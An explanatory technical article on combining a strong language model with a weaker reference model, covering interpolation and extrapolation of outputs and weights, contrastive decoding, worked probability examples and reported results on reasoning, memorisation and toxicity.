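# Blending a Model with a Weaker Reference Model to Reduce Unwanted Learned Behaviour

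## What does it mean to blend a model with a weaker one?

Blending with a reference model is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves after its main training. Training on a large amount of text gives a model useful abilities but also unwanted habits. It may repeat itself, reproduce pages of a copyrighted novel, or start giving harmful advice after further training on badly chosen examples. Retraining from scratch usually costs too much, so blending methods combine the capable model, called the strong model, with a weaker one, called the reference model. The reference model might be a smaller model, an early version of the strong model, or one trained on carefully vetted text.

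Some of these methods move the strong model towards the weaker reference model, while others move it away, using the weaker model as an example of what to avoid. Both approaches have worked, on different problems, and both can be written as the same operation with a different value of a single number.

### Tokens, logits and weights

A language model takes in text and estimates which token comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In a step called decoding, software picks one token from this distribution. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model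 again.

The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token. A weighted sum of two models' logits therefore gives the same distribution, after normalization, as a weighted sum of their log-probabilities, and papers use the two interchangeably.

A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that general training produced and is a shorter round of training on narrower data, such as worked mathematics solutions.

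One more tool measures how far a distribution p lies from another, q. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when p and q are identical, and large when tokens sampled often from p have almost no probability under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping p and q generally changes the value.

### Two ways to blend

The first way mixes outputs. At each step both models run on the same text, and the blend is

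$$\log p_w=(1-w)\log p_{\text{ref}}+w\log p_{\text{strong}}+\text{constant}$$

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number w, the mixing weight, is a position on the line through the two models. At w = 0 the blend is the reference and at w = 1 it is the strong model. Values in between are interpolation. Above 1 the formula still works, but the reference now enters with a minus sign, and the blend lands beyond the strong model on the side away from the reference. That is extrapolation.

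Papers rarely use this notation, but their coefficients can be converted to w. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weak model's logits from a strong one's. In the version tested in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023), the strength of the contrast is β, and w = 1 + β. The method in *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model that may have memorised copyrighted text close to one trained only on openly licensed text. Its coefficient λ gives w = 1/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats blending with a reference and contrasting with a weaker model as separate families of method. When the contrast is between two models' logits, they differ only in whether w is below or above 1.

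The second way mixes the weights themselves, number by number:

$$\theta_w=(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+w\,\theta_{\text{strong}}$$

Here θ stands for the full list of a model's weights. The result is one ordinary model, which takes no more compute to run than either parent, whereas an output blend has to run both at every token. But the two models must have the same architecture, and they usually need a shared training history too. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that averaging all the layers of two networks typically yields one no more accurate than a random network. A model and its own fine-tuned version tend to be an exception. The two kinds of blend give exactly the same outputs if the models differ only in their final linear layer; otherwise their outputs can differ.

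### Two small examples

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: the correct one, a common error, and an irrelevant one. The strong model gives the correct token the highest probability, but only by a small margin. The weaker reference model produces the common error most of the time.

| | Correct | Common error | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (w = 0) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Interpolation (w = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
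| Strong model (w = 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation (w = 2) | 0.79 | 0.145 | 0.063 |

At w = 2, the formula squares each of the strong model's probabilities and divides by the reference's. This gives 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 for the correct token, 0.16/0.7 ≈ 0.23 for the error and 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for junk. Dividing each by their sum gives the last row. The correct token rises from 0.50 to 0.79, although neither model gave it more than 0.50. Interpolation instead lowers the correct token's probability and makes the error the most likely token again.

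In the second example, the strong model has memorised a passage and assigns nearly all its probability to the passage's next token. The reference model was never trained on that passage and splits its probability between two ordinary continuations.

| | Memorised token | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (w = 0) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Interpolation (w = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
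| Strong model (w = 1) | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The halfway blend takes the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities for each token. This gives √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14 for the memorised token and √(0.01 × 0.49) = 0.07 for each alternative, which rescale to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The strong model's KL divergence from the reference is 3.74 nats, while the blend's is only 1.27. Copying a long passage requires picking the memorised token dozens of times in a row, so a probability of 0.50 at each step makes a full copy unlikely. Extrapolating to w = 2 would raise the memorised token's probability above 0.9999.

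### Multiplying against averaging

The output blend is a geometric mixture, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. The obvious alternative is a plain average, (1 − w) p_ref + w p_strong. In the memorisation example at w = 0.5, both methods give 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but only because the numbers are symmetrical. If the reference's probability for the memorised token drops from 0.02 to 0.0002, with the two alternatives sharing the rest, the plain average still gives that token 0.49, while the geometric mixture gives it 0.09.

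So in a geometric mixture, a token needs support from both models. *Gated Linear Networks* (2019) describes each forecaster in such a mixture as having "the right of veto", because one probability near zero makes the whole product small. Forecasting researchers call geometric mixing logarithmic pooling and ordinary averaging linear pooling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a milder example, in which two experts put an outcome at 36% and 5%. Linear pooling gives 20.5%, while logarithmic pooling gives 15%.

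The geometric mixture and the plain average minimise different sums of KL divergences. For w between 0 and 1, the geometric mixture is the distribution p that minimises (1 − w) KL(p‖p_ref) + w KL(p‖p_strong), while the plain average minimises (1 − w) KL(p_ref‖p) + w KL(p_strong‖p). The first sum penalises a blend for putting probability where either model has almost none, and the second penalises it for leaving out anything to which either model gives high probability. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive both from one general result and call the first kind of blend consensus-seeking and the second coverage-seeking.

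Seeking consensus seems right if the aim is to remove something only one model does, and consensus-seeking blends consistently beat averaging in tests by Chan and colleagues on several text-generation tasks. How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Grounded Decoding* (2026), which blends one model's predictions under two different prompts, also found the geometric form better on factuality and citations, but by a small enough margin that averaging is a reasonable choice. Extrapolation all but rules out plain averaging, because it can produce negative probabilities. With w = 3 in the first example, the common error gets a probability of 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2.

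Most methods blend one token at a time, but a blend that is a fair compromise at every token may not be one over a whole text. Chan and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small early language model. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two sets of predictions, hoping to get physicists who also wrote. Blending token by token put too much probability on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan.", because an opening word like "a" is likely under both prompts whatever follows it. When they instead multiplied the probabilities of whole completions, the scores correlated at 0.96 with those from a prompt asking directly for a physicist and author, compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token scores. This was a toy experiment with 200 completions, but the same mismatch can arise in any token-by-token blend.

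### Which way to move

Take any prompt where one token is right and another is the fault, and let L be the logarithm of the odds of the fault against the right token. The output blend gives

$$L_w=L_{\text{strong}}+(w-1)\,(L_{\text{strong}}-L_{\text{ref}})$$

The sign of the last bracket determines whether to raise or lower w. If the reference shows the fault more strongly than the strong model does, the bracket is negative, and raising w above 1 reduces the fault. If only the strong model has the fault, the bracket is positive, and lowering w to move the blend towards the reference reduces it. If both models have the fault equally, the bracket is zero and changing w has no effect on it. This happens, for example, when both learned the same misconception from the same web pages with the same confidence.

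The effect of extrapolation depends on the odds between tokens, not their raw probabilities. Both models in the first example give junk a probability of 0.10, but extrapolation cuts it to 0.063 because the odds of junk against the correct token are much higher in the reference.

The equation also shows two problems with blending. The first is that a single value of w affects every trait of the model at once. If a strong model had both faults from the tables, and the reference had the corresponding probabilities, setting w = 0.5 would halve the chance of the memorised token but raise the common error from 0.40 to 0.56. The second problem occurs only with extrapolation. If the first example also included a nonsense token with probability 0.001 in the strong model and one in ten million in the reference, its score at w = 2 would be 0.001² divided by 0.0000001, which is 10, and it would take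 about 86% of the probability in the blend. O'Brien and Lewis therefore first discard every token that is less than a tenth as probable as the strong model's most likely token.

For weight blends the rule is only a guess, since a network's outputs do not change in proportion to its weights. The guess held up in an experiment at the Indian company Gnani.AI. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, had trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, with a second model as the judge. It got better at knowledge, code and reasoning but lost 24 to 38 points on four benchmarks where the answer is a short span copied from a passage. The parent checkpoint did not have this fault, so the rule points back towards the parent. An equal blend of the two sets of weights recovered 41% of the loss on average, and extrapolating beyond the judge-trained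 model deepened it by 36%. (Blending was the cheap repair, not the best one. Further training on the parent's predictions recovered 84%.)

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found both directions useful within one set of experiments. They trained Alibaba's Qwen models on mathematics in two ways, then moved along the line between the weights before and after training. Imitating fixed worked solutions raised one 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 9.8 points but lowered its score on a set of other tasks by 4.5. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score by 6.5 points and did not lower the other score. The values of w that improved both scores over the trained model were below 1 for the imitation-trained models and above 1 for the reinforcement-trained ones. This is roughly what the rule predicts, because imitation had introduced a fault that the starting model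 lacked, while after reinforcement learning the main remaining weakness was in mathematics, where the starting model was worse.

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Guidance as Variance Matching* that doesn't fit the explanation that extrapolation works because the weaker model has more of the same fault. They blended two image generators trained on different data, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas. Extrapolating in either direction improved two standard measures of image quality, and every blend in between was worse than either model alone. If one model simply had more of the fault, only one direction should have helped. They argue that extrapolation in image generators mainly restores variation that each model's predictions lack, rather than cancelling errors. It is uncertain how far this argument applies to text, because these generators predict an average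 image at each step, while a language model outputs a whole distribution.

### Kinds of weakness

"Weaker" can mean several things, and they are not interchangeable.

| How the reference is weaker | Fault it suits | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Faults that shrink as models grow, such as generic or repetitive text | Away |
| Less trained (an earlier checkpoint) | Faults that fade during training | Away |
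| Less trained (an earlier checkpoint) | Faults that appear late in training | Towards |
| Untuned | Side effects of fine-tuning, such as lost skills | Towards |
| Trained on less or cleaner data | Memorised passages, planted behaviour | Towards |
| A damaged copy of the strong model | Faults that the same damage makes worse | Away |

Pushing away from the reference works only if the reference is wrong in the same places as the strong model. The cleanest test comes from *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024), which made two damaged copies of a good image generator by randomly switching off 5% of the internal signals in one and 10% in the other. Measured by FID, a distance from real images where lower is better, the original scored 2.56 and the copies 4.98 and 15.00. Extrapolating from the worse copy through the better one, with w =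 2.25, brought the score to 2.55, essentially undoing the damage. If the reference's error is exactly double the strong model's, the two cancel at w = 2. When one copy had this damage and the other had extra noise in its input, no amount of extrapolation helped.

Undertraining seems to be the most useful natural weakness. Karras and colleagues went from 2.56 to 1.51 with a reference that was only less trained, to 2.13 with one that was only smaller, and to 1.34 with one that was both. Results for language models are similar. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, O'Brien and Lewis measured 51.0% for a 65-billion-parameter model alone and 56.8% after pushing it away from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter reference lowered the score to 49.9%, but a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. *Contrastive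 Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compared earlier checkpoints, smaller models and copies with part of their attention mechanism switched off. All helped somewhat, and earlier checkpoints helped most.

Using a damaged copy of the strong model avoids training a second one, but the damage can leave too little information in the copy's predictions. One method uses a prediction from a middle layer of the strong model as the reference. *PruneCD* (2025) found that such predictions are very spread out, with an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. Subtracting a nearly flat distribution only sharpens the strong model's existing preferences, including its errors. *PruneCD* instead removes eight middle layers and lets the rest of the network finish the computation, which retains more of the full model's top candidates.

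Pulling towards a reference requires one that lacks the fault. Apart from that, the better the reference is, the less ability the blend loses. He and colleagues pull towards their reference, which is useful because its training data is restricted to openly licensed text. Karras and colleagues, who pushed away from theirs, gained nothing from limiting its training data.

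## How does contrastive decoding subtract a weaker model's errors?

Contrastive decoding scores each possible next token by how much more probable it is under a strong model than under a weaker one, called the amateur. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Contrastive Decoding* as a remedy for two faults in machine-written text. Always choosing the most likely token makes the text repetitive. When GPT-2 XL generated text this way, 71% of the four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 40% for the much larger GPT-3. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities avoids always making the same choice, but an unlucky draw can send the text off topic. Both faults are worse in small models than in large ones, so raising w above 1 should reduce them.

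### The algorithm

Each step goes as follows.

1. Run both models on the text so far.
2. Find the strong model's most likely token, and discard every token with less than a fraction α of its probability. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. This filter is called the plausibility mask.
3. Score each remaining token x by log p_strong(x) − log p_amateur(x).
4. Extend the text with the tokens that score best. Li and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five partial texts with the highest total scores and drops the rest.

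The score in step 3 has no separate term for the strong model's probability, so it ranks tokens as the output blend would at a very large w. Only the mask limits which tokens can be chosen.

The difference between the two models' log-probabilities is a better target than the strong model's probability alone because it ranks human-written passages above repetitive ones. On Wikipedia text, repetitive passages averaged a log-probability of −0.79 per token under the strong model and the human-written originals averaged −3.20, so a search for the most probable text leads to repetition. The difference between the models averaged 0.21 for the repetitive passages and 0.62 for the human ones. The difference is smaller for repetitive passages because the amateur model gives repetition nearly as high a probability as the strong model does.

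### Why the mask is needed

Suppose both models give an obvious next token a probability of 0.6, while an odd token has a probability of 0.05 in the strong model and 0.005 in the amateur. The obvious token scores log(0.6/0.6) = 0 and the odd one scores log(0.05/0.005) ≈ 2.3, so the odd token ranks higher, although the strong model gives it only a twelfth of the probability. With α = 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of 0.6, or 0.06, so the odd token is excluded because its probability in the strong model is only 0.05.

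Real vocabularies contain much worse cases. For a prompt with "1961" as a sensible continuation, Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring token was "NetMessage". The strong model assigned it a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur assigned it a probability tens of thousands of times smaller.

The mask also protects tokens that both models predict with high confidence. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its contrastive score is therefore close to zero, lower than that of many bad continuations. But at α = 0.1 the mask removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which leaves only "orn". At this α, whenever the top token's probability exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, all the other tokens together fall below the cut-off, so the amateur has no influence on the choice.

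Removing the mask lowered the method's MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Choosing the amateur

Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the strong model's family as the weaker model. They paired a 125-million-parameter OPT model with the 13-billion one, and GPT-2 small with GPT-2 XL. A wider gap in size gave better text, but only up to a point. A trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences, lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73 because its mistakes are too crude to match the strong model's.

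They also adjusted the amateur's temperature, a number that divides its logits before the softmax. A high temperature flattens the amateur's distribution until subtracting it hardly changes the ranking, and the repetition comes back. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the amateur's most likely tokens, which are often the repetitive ones. They chose 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT.

The third choice was to hide all but the last token of the prompt from the amateur. The amateur then gives a low probability to continuations that make sense only in light of the full prompt, which raises their score and keeps the text on topic. This seems to account for much of the gain in coherence, which Li and colleagues measured by comparing numerical summaries of the prompt's and the continuation's meaning. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia prompts, contrastive decoding scored 0.69 with the prompt hidden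 and 0.60 with it visible, compared with 0.57 for ordinary sampling. Human raters preferred the hidden-prompt version by only 42% to 40%.

### Results on long passages

In the main test, the models received the first 32 words of news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories, and wrote 256 more tokens. The figures below are for OPT-13B on Wikipedia. Diversity scores fall towards 0 as a text repeats more short sequences. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

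| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Across all settings, raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as they did text from nucleus sampling, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. The lead was smaller with the larger model. On Wikipedia prompts, raters preferred contrastive decoding for coherence by 71% to 20% with GPT-2 XL and by 56% to 24% with OPT-13B.

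Contrastive search, which needs only one model, soon beat contrastive decoding in a human evaluation. It chooses among the strong model's few most likely tokens, penalising any whose internal representation closely resembles that of an earlier token. In Su and Xu (2022), *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, four graders compared the two methods on 150 prompts. They chose contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. Su is one of the inventors of contrastive search. Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the MAUVE scores in the table.

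### A gentler version for reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis rewrote the score so that its strength could vary:

$$s=(1+\beta)\,s_{\text{strong}}-\beta\,s_{\text{amateur}}$$

Here s stands for a token's logit. The two coefficients add up to 1, so the result stays on roughly the same scale as the strong model's logits. As before, w = 1 + β. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark that Meta's LLaMA models solved, with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur.

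| Mixing weight | 7B model | 13B model | 30B model | 65B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (no amateur) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| w = 1.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| w = 1.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| w = 2 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

A moderate w helped at every model size. At w = 2, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than with no amateur, so the original method's very large w would be a poor choice here. The amateur also helped under majority voting, raising the score from 68.0% to 74.0% when the most common of 20 sampled answers was used. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible ending to a description, the score rose from 84.2% to 88.0%.

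Performance on other tasks got worse. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on trivia questions and from 60.0% to 57.8% on a test of science facts. The 30-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points on commonsense questions. Results on bare arithmetic, such as multiplication, were slightly worse, and results on the school problems didn't improve consistently unless the model wrote out its reasoning.

It is less certain which reasoning errors the subtraction fixes. O'Brien and Lewis found that the solutions copied fewer words from the question. They also sorted the errors on 100 problems by hand and counted fewer missing steps (20 against 22) and fewer misunderstandings (21 against 24), but more arithmetic slips (8 against 4). These counts are too small to prove much, though the increase in arithmetic slips fits the results on bare sums.

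### Later tests

All the LLaMA models in that study had only general training on text. The method has much less effect on chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the same mathematics benchmark on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*.

| Llama 2 size | Pretrained, alone | Pretrained, with contrast | Chat, alone | Chat, with contrast |
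|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.9 | 17.2 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| 13B | 28.8 | 33.4 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| 70B | 57.4 | 63.9 | 51.9 | 52.2 |

They give two reasons that bear directly on contrastive decoding: chat models already repeat themselves much less, and their predictions are more concentrated. The average entropy of the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions on these problems fell from 1.05 before chat training to 0.27 after it. When the distribution is concentrated, few tokens pass the mask's cut-off, so the amateur's scores can affect the choice among only those few.

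Even these gains depend on tuning the strength for each task. With one fixed setting, the method's average score relative to the best method on each task dropped by 9.4% on the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model and 3.4% on the chat version. The one good result for chat models was on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, where contrastive decoding had the highest win rate of the 14 methods, 81.2% compared with 76.4% for always choosing the most likely token.

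The advice to use the smallest amateur has an exception too. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) tested a Llama 2 7B model that scored 27.1% after low-compute fine-tuning on a particular task. Subtracting a 1.1-billion-parameter model raised the score to 28.4%, while subtracting the original Llama 2 7B raised it to 33.1%. This is likely because the fine-tuned model and the original differ mainly in what the fine-tuning added, so subtracting the original isolates that addition.

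### Recovering the cost

O'Brien and Lewis estimated that the small amateur added only 3.25% to the 65-billion-parameter model's computation. It can add a far larger share to the running time, because small models don't run as fast as their size suggests. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured 3.8 milliseconds per token for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 7.0 for an 8-billion-parameter one on one graphics processor.

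Speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up large models, can recover lost time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The software accepts each drafted token x with probability p_target(x)/p_draft(x), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability. The output has exactly the same distribution as it would without drafting.

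Contrastive decoding already uses a small model, the amateur, so Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, used it to write the draft and tested that draft against the contrastive blend instead of the strong model. Accuracy was 64.4% both with and without drafting, using Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on school mathematics. In the one worked solution they print, the rejected tokens were mostly numbers, operations, names and the openings of sentences, while the routine words in between came from the amateur.

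Their speed-up of 3.32 times on those problems is a calculation, not a measurement. If the amateur drafts four tokens at a time, the software accepts each with probability λ, and an amateur step takes a fraction c of a strong-model step, the expected speed-up over the strong model alone is

$$\frac{1-\lambda^{5}}{(1-\lambda)(1+4c+c\lambda^{4})}$$

Yuan and colleagues assumed c = 0.05, so a speed-up of 3.32 corresponds to a λ of about 0.90. For the pair of Llama models that Liu and colleagues timed, c is about 0.55, and the same λ would give a speed-up of only 1.15.

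The measured gains are modest. With strong models of about 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that speculative contrastive decoding ran on average 1.05 to 1.43 times as fast as plain contrastive decoding, though it was slower on some tasks. The strong Llama model with no amateur was already 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast, so the drafts did little more than make up for the time spent running the amateur. A larger w also works against the speedup, because it moves the blend away from the model that writes the drafts. With a 70-billion-parameter strong model, the speedup was larger, at 1.69 to 1.79 times.

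Liu and colleagues speed up decoding further by leaving the amateur out of the drafting. A tiny add-on network, trained to imitate the strong model, writes each draft token in about 0.6 milliseconds, and the amateur only helps check the drafts. This ran 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as plain contrastive decoding. It works because the subtraction usually changes little. At 64% of positions, the two models' probabilities for the blend's top token were within about 28% of each other. Using the amateur still slows decoding, however. On the mathematics problems, the add-on network was 2.55 times as fast when paired with the strong model alone, but 1.75 times as fast when the amateur helped with the check.

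### Rewriting toxic training text

The extra computation matters less if contrastive decoding is used only once, to generate training data for an ordinary model. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) does this, using an instruction-trained model as the strong model and the same model before that training as the amateur. The resulting text emphasises what the instruction training added, and a model of any size or design can learn from it.

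Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a similar idea to clean up hate speech in training data. Their amateur is a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the hate speech. They prompt a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite each toxic passage harmlessly. At every token, the method measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. The further apart they are, the more tokens it penalises and the more heavily it penalises them. It penalises only tokens that are more probable under the toxic model, because ordinary contrastive decoding tended to make the rewrites incoherent. No single w describes this scheme, since most logits stay the same. The method samples several rewrites and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

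Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten text and had each write 25 short continuations of prompts about various social groups. For GPT-2 XL, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best earlier method they tried lowered it to 0.42. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.59 to 0.16. Toxicity about disability also fell, from 0.40 to 0.19 for GPT-2 XL, although they had left that subject out of the rewritten data.

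The same automatic classifier chose among the rewrites and graded the final models, which could make the result look better than it is. A comparison without the choosing step suggests that the contrast caused most of the improvement. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on rewrites made with the instruction alone gave a score of 0.48, and adding the contrast lowered it to 0.26.

The cleaner models wrote less varied and, by one measure, less fluent text. The share of distinct word pairs in GPT-2 XL's continuations fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a separate model, and a higher value is used here as a sign of poor fluency. The benefit also depended on a fairly weak rewriter. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, the contrast had almost no effect on toxicity and slightly lowered the quality of the text.

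## Why should a weaker model show where a stronger one goes wrong?

Extrapolation depends on an assumption about errors: the weaker model goes wrong in the same places as the strong one and in the same direction, only further. Take the log-odds between a right token and a wrong one. Suppose the strong model's value is off by e and the reference's is off by k times e, with k above 1. The blend is then off by

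$$(1-w)\,ke+we=e\,[\,k-w(k-1)\,]$$

which is zero at w = k/(k − 1). If the reference's error is three times as large, w = 1.5 removes it. If it is only a tenth larger, removing it takes w = 11.

Extrapolation worsens errors that the models do not share. It multiplies the strong model's own errors by w and adds the reference's own errors, multiplied by w − 1. If these errors are independent and equally large, the blend's error at w = 2 is typically about 2.2 times the strong model's. Extrapolation therefore helps only if the shared errors outweigh the rest.

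Karras and colleagues give a reason to expect the two models to share much of their error. Training penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a real example, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, and a weaker model spreads it more widely still. Two models also differ by chance, for instance in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The gap in quality has to be large enough for the systematic difference to outweigh the chance ones.

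### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, make the idea precise for language models of one family, which share training data and design and differ mainly in size. If a token's logit is lower in the large model than in the small one, it would presumably be lower still in an even larger model. Subtracting the small model's logits from the large model's continues that trend.

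They write the contrastive logit as the strong model's logit minus 1/T times the amateur's, where T is the amateur's temperature. Their theorem has two conditions:

1. T is greater than 1.
2. Each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size.

The contrastive logit then equals (1 − 1/T) times the logit of a hypothetical model of size

$$s^{*}=s_{\text{strong}}\left(\frac{s_{\text{strong}}}{s_{\text{amateur}}}\right)^{1/(T-1)}$$

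In this report's notation, w = T/(T − 1), so the exponent is w − 1. If each token's logit is a + b log s, where a and b depend on the token, then the blend's logit is a + b[(1 − w) log s_amateur + w log s_strong], which is the same linear function evaluated at log s*. The factor 1 − 1/T equals 1/w and only flattens the distribution.

For the 65-billion-parameter model and 1.5-billion-parameter amateur that O'Brien and Lewis tested on school mathematics, the formula equates w = 1.25 with a model of about 170 billion parameters, w = 1.5 with about 430 billion and w = 2 with 2.8 trillion. But at w = 2, the blend solved fewer problems than the strong model alone. A real 2.8-trillion-parameter model of the same family would be very unlikely to do worse than the 65-billion one, so the straight line must stop fitting somewhere between those sizes. Chang and colleagues think the best strength varies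 between tasks because the line fits some tasks worse than others, and a smaller step does less damage where the fit is poor.

The theorem also fits two common practices. The first is to choose an amateur much smaller than the strong model, since a wider gap in size gives a longer stretch of the line to extrapolate from. The second is to take both models from the same family, since subtracting a model trained on other text reverses that text's leanings. For example, if the amateur mentions one politician more often than the strong model does, the blend will favour the politician's rival, regardless of the facts.

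Chang and colleagues' theory does not cover the original method, though. Li and colleagues used T = 1 for OPT, which makes w infinite, and T = 0.5 for GPT-2, which doubles the amateur's logits and puts the result off the line. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why low temperatures help with creative writing.

### Obvious blindness

Linear extrapolation can go wrong when the amateur already predicts the right answer. Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness" and illustrate it with a question whose clues point to bees. Both models predict "bees", but only the large one also gives some probability to "invertebrates", a poorer answer because many invertebrates cannot fly. The probability of "invertebrates" therefore rises steeply from the small model to the large one, while that of "bees" hardly changes, so extrapolation ranks "invertebrates"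 first.

Suppose both models give the obvious token a probability of 0.6, while a rarer token has 0.08 in the strong model and 0.008 in the amateur. At w = 2, the rarer token scores higher, with 0.08²/0.008 = 0.8 against 0.6²/0.6 = 0.6 for the obvious one. The plausibility mask does not prevent this at α = 0.1, because the rarer token's 0.08 is above the cut-off of 0.06. Raising α to 0.14 would exclude the token, but a stricter mask also makes the text less varied. Lowering w below about 1.9 would also keep the obvious token ahead.

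The mistake is to assume that one tenfold rise will be followed by another. Chang and colleagues' remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, extrapolates the probabilities and lets them level off. It fits an exponential curve to each token's probability, including data from models of intermediate size, and the curve approaches a limit as models grow. Suppose a model halfway between the weaker and stronger models on the logarithmic scale gives the rarer token a probability of 0.06. The probability then goes from 0.008 to 0.06 to 0.08, and an exponential curve through those points levels off at about 0.09. The obvious token stays at 0.6, so it remains much more likely.

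Running a family of models at every token would take too much compute, so Chang and colleagues fine-tune the amateur in advance until subtracting it gives probabilities close to the predicted limits. During this training, a small network fits a curve that ends at the blend's current prediction and passes as close as possible to the family's actual probabilities. If the fit is poor, the training adjusts the amateur. They trained on a million lines of Wikipedia, and the finished method takes no more compute to run than contrastive decoding.

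The table shows perplexity on the correct answers to several question sets, where lower is better. The strong model is Pythia 6.9B, and the amateur has 70 million parameters.

| Test | 6.9B alone | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic decoding | 12B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC science, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
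| QASC science, with the relevant facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |

The two QASC rows are the best evidence for obvious blindness. With only the question, contrastive decoding and the asymptotic version perform about equally. Adding the relevant facts makes the answer easy, and contrastive decoding then gains almost nothing over the strong model, while the asymptotic version gains a good deal. Accuracy changes less than perplexity. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy is 65.8% for the strong model, 67.1% with contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the asymptotic version.

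Chang and colleagues measured the share of named people, places and things in open-ended writing that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. With OPT 6.7B and one common sampling setting, this share fell from 36.0% under contrastive decoding to 32.3% under their method. But the share of badly repetitive continuations rose from 2.5% to 5.2%, so some of the original repetition problem returned.

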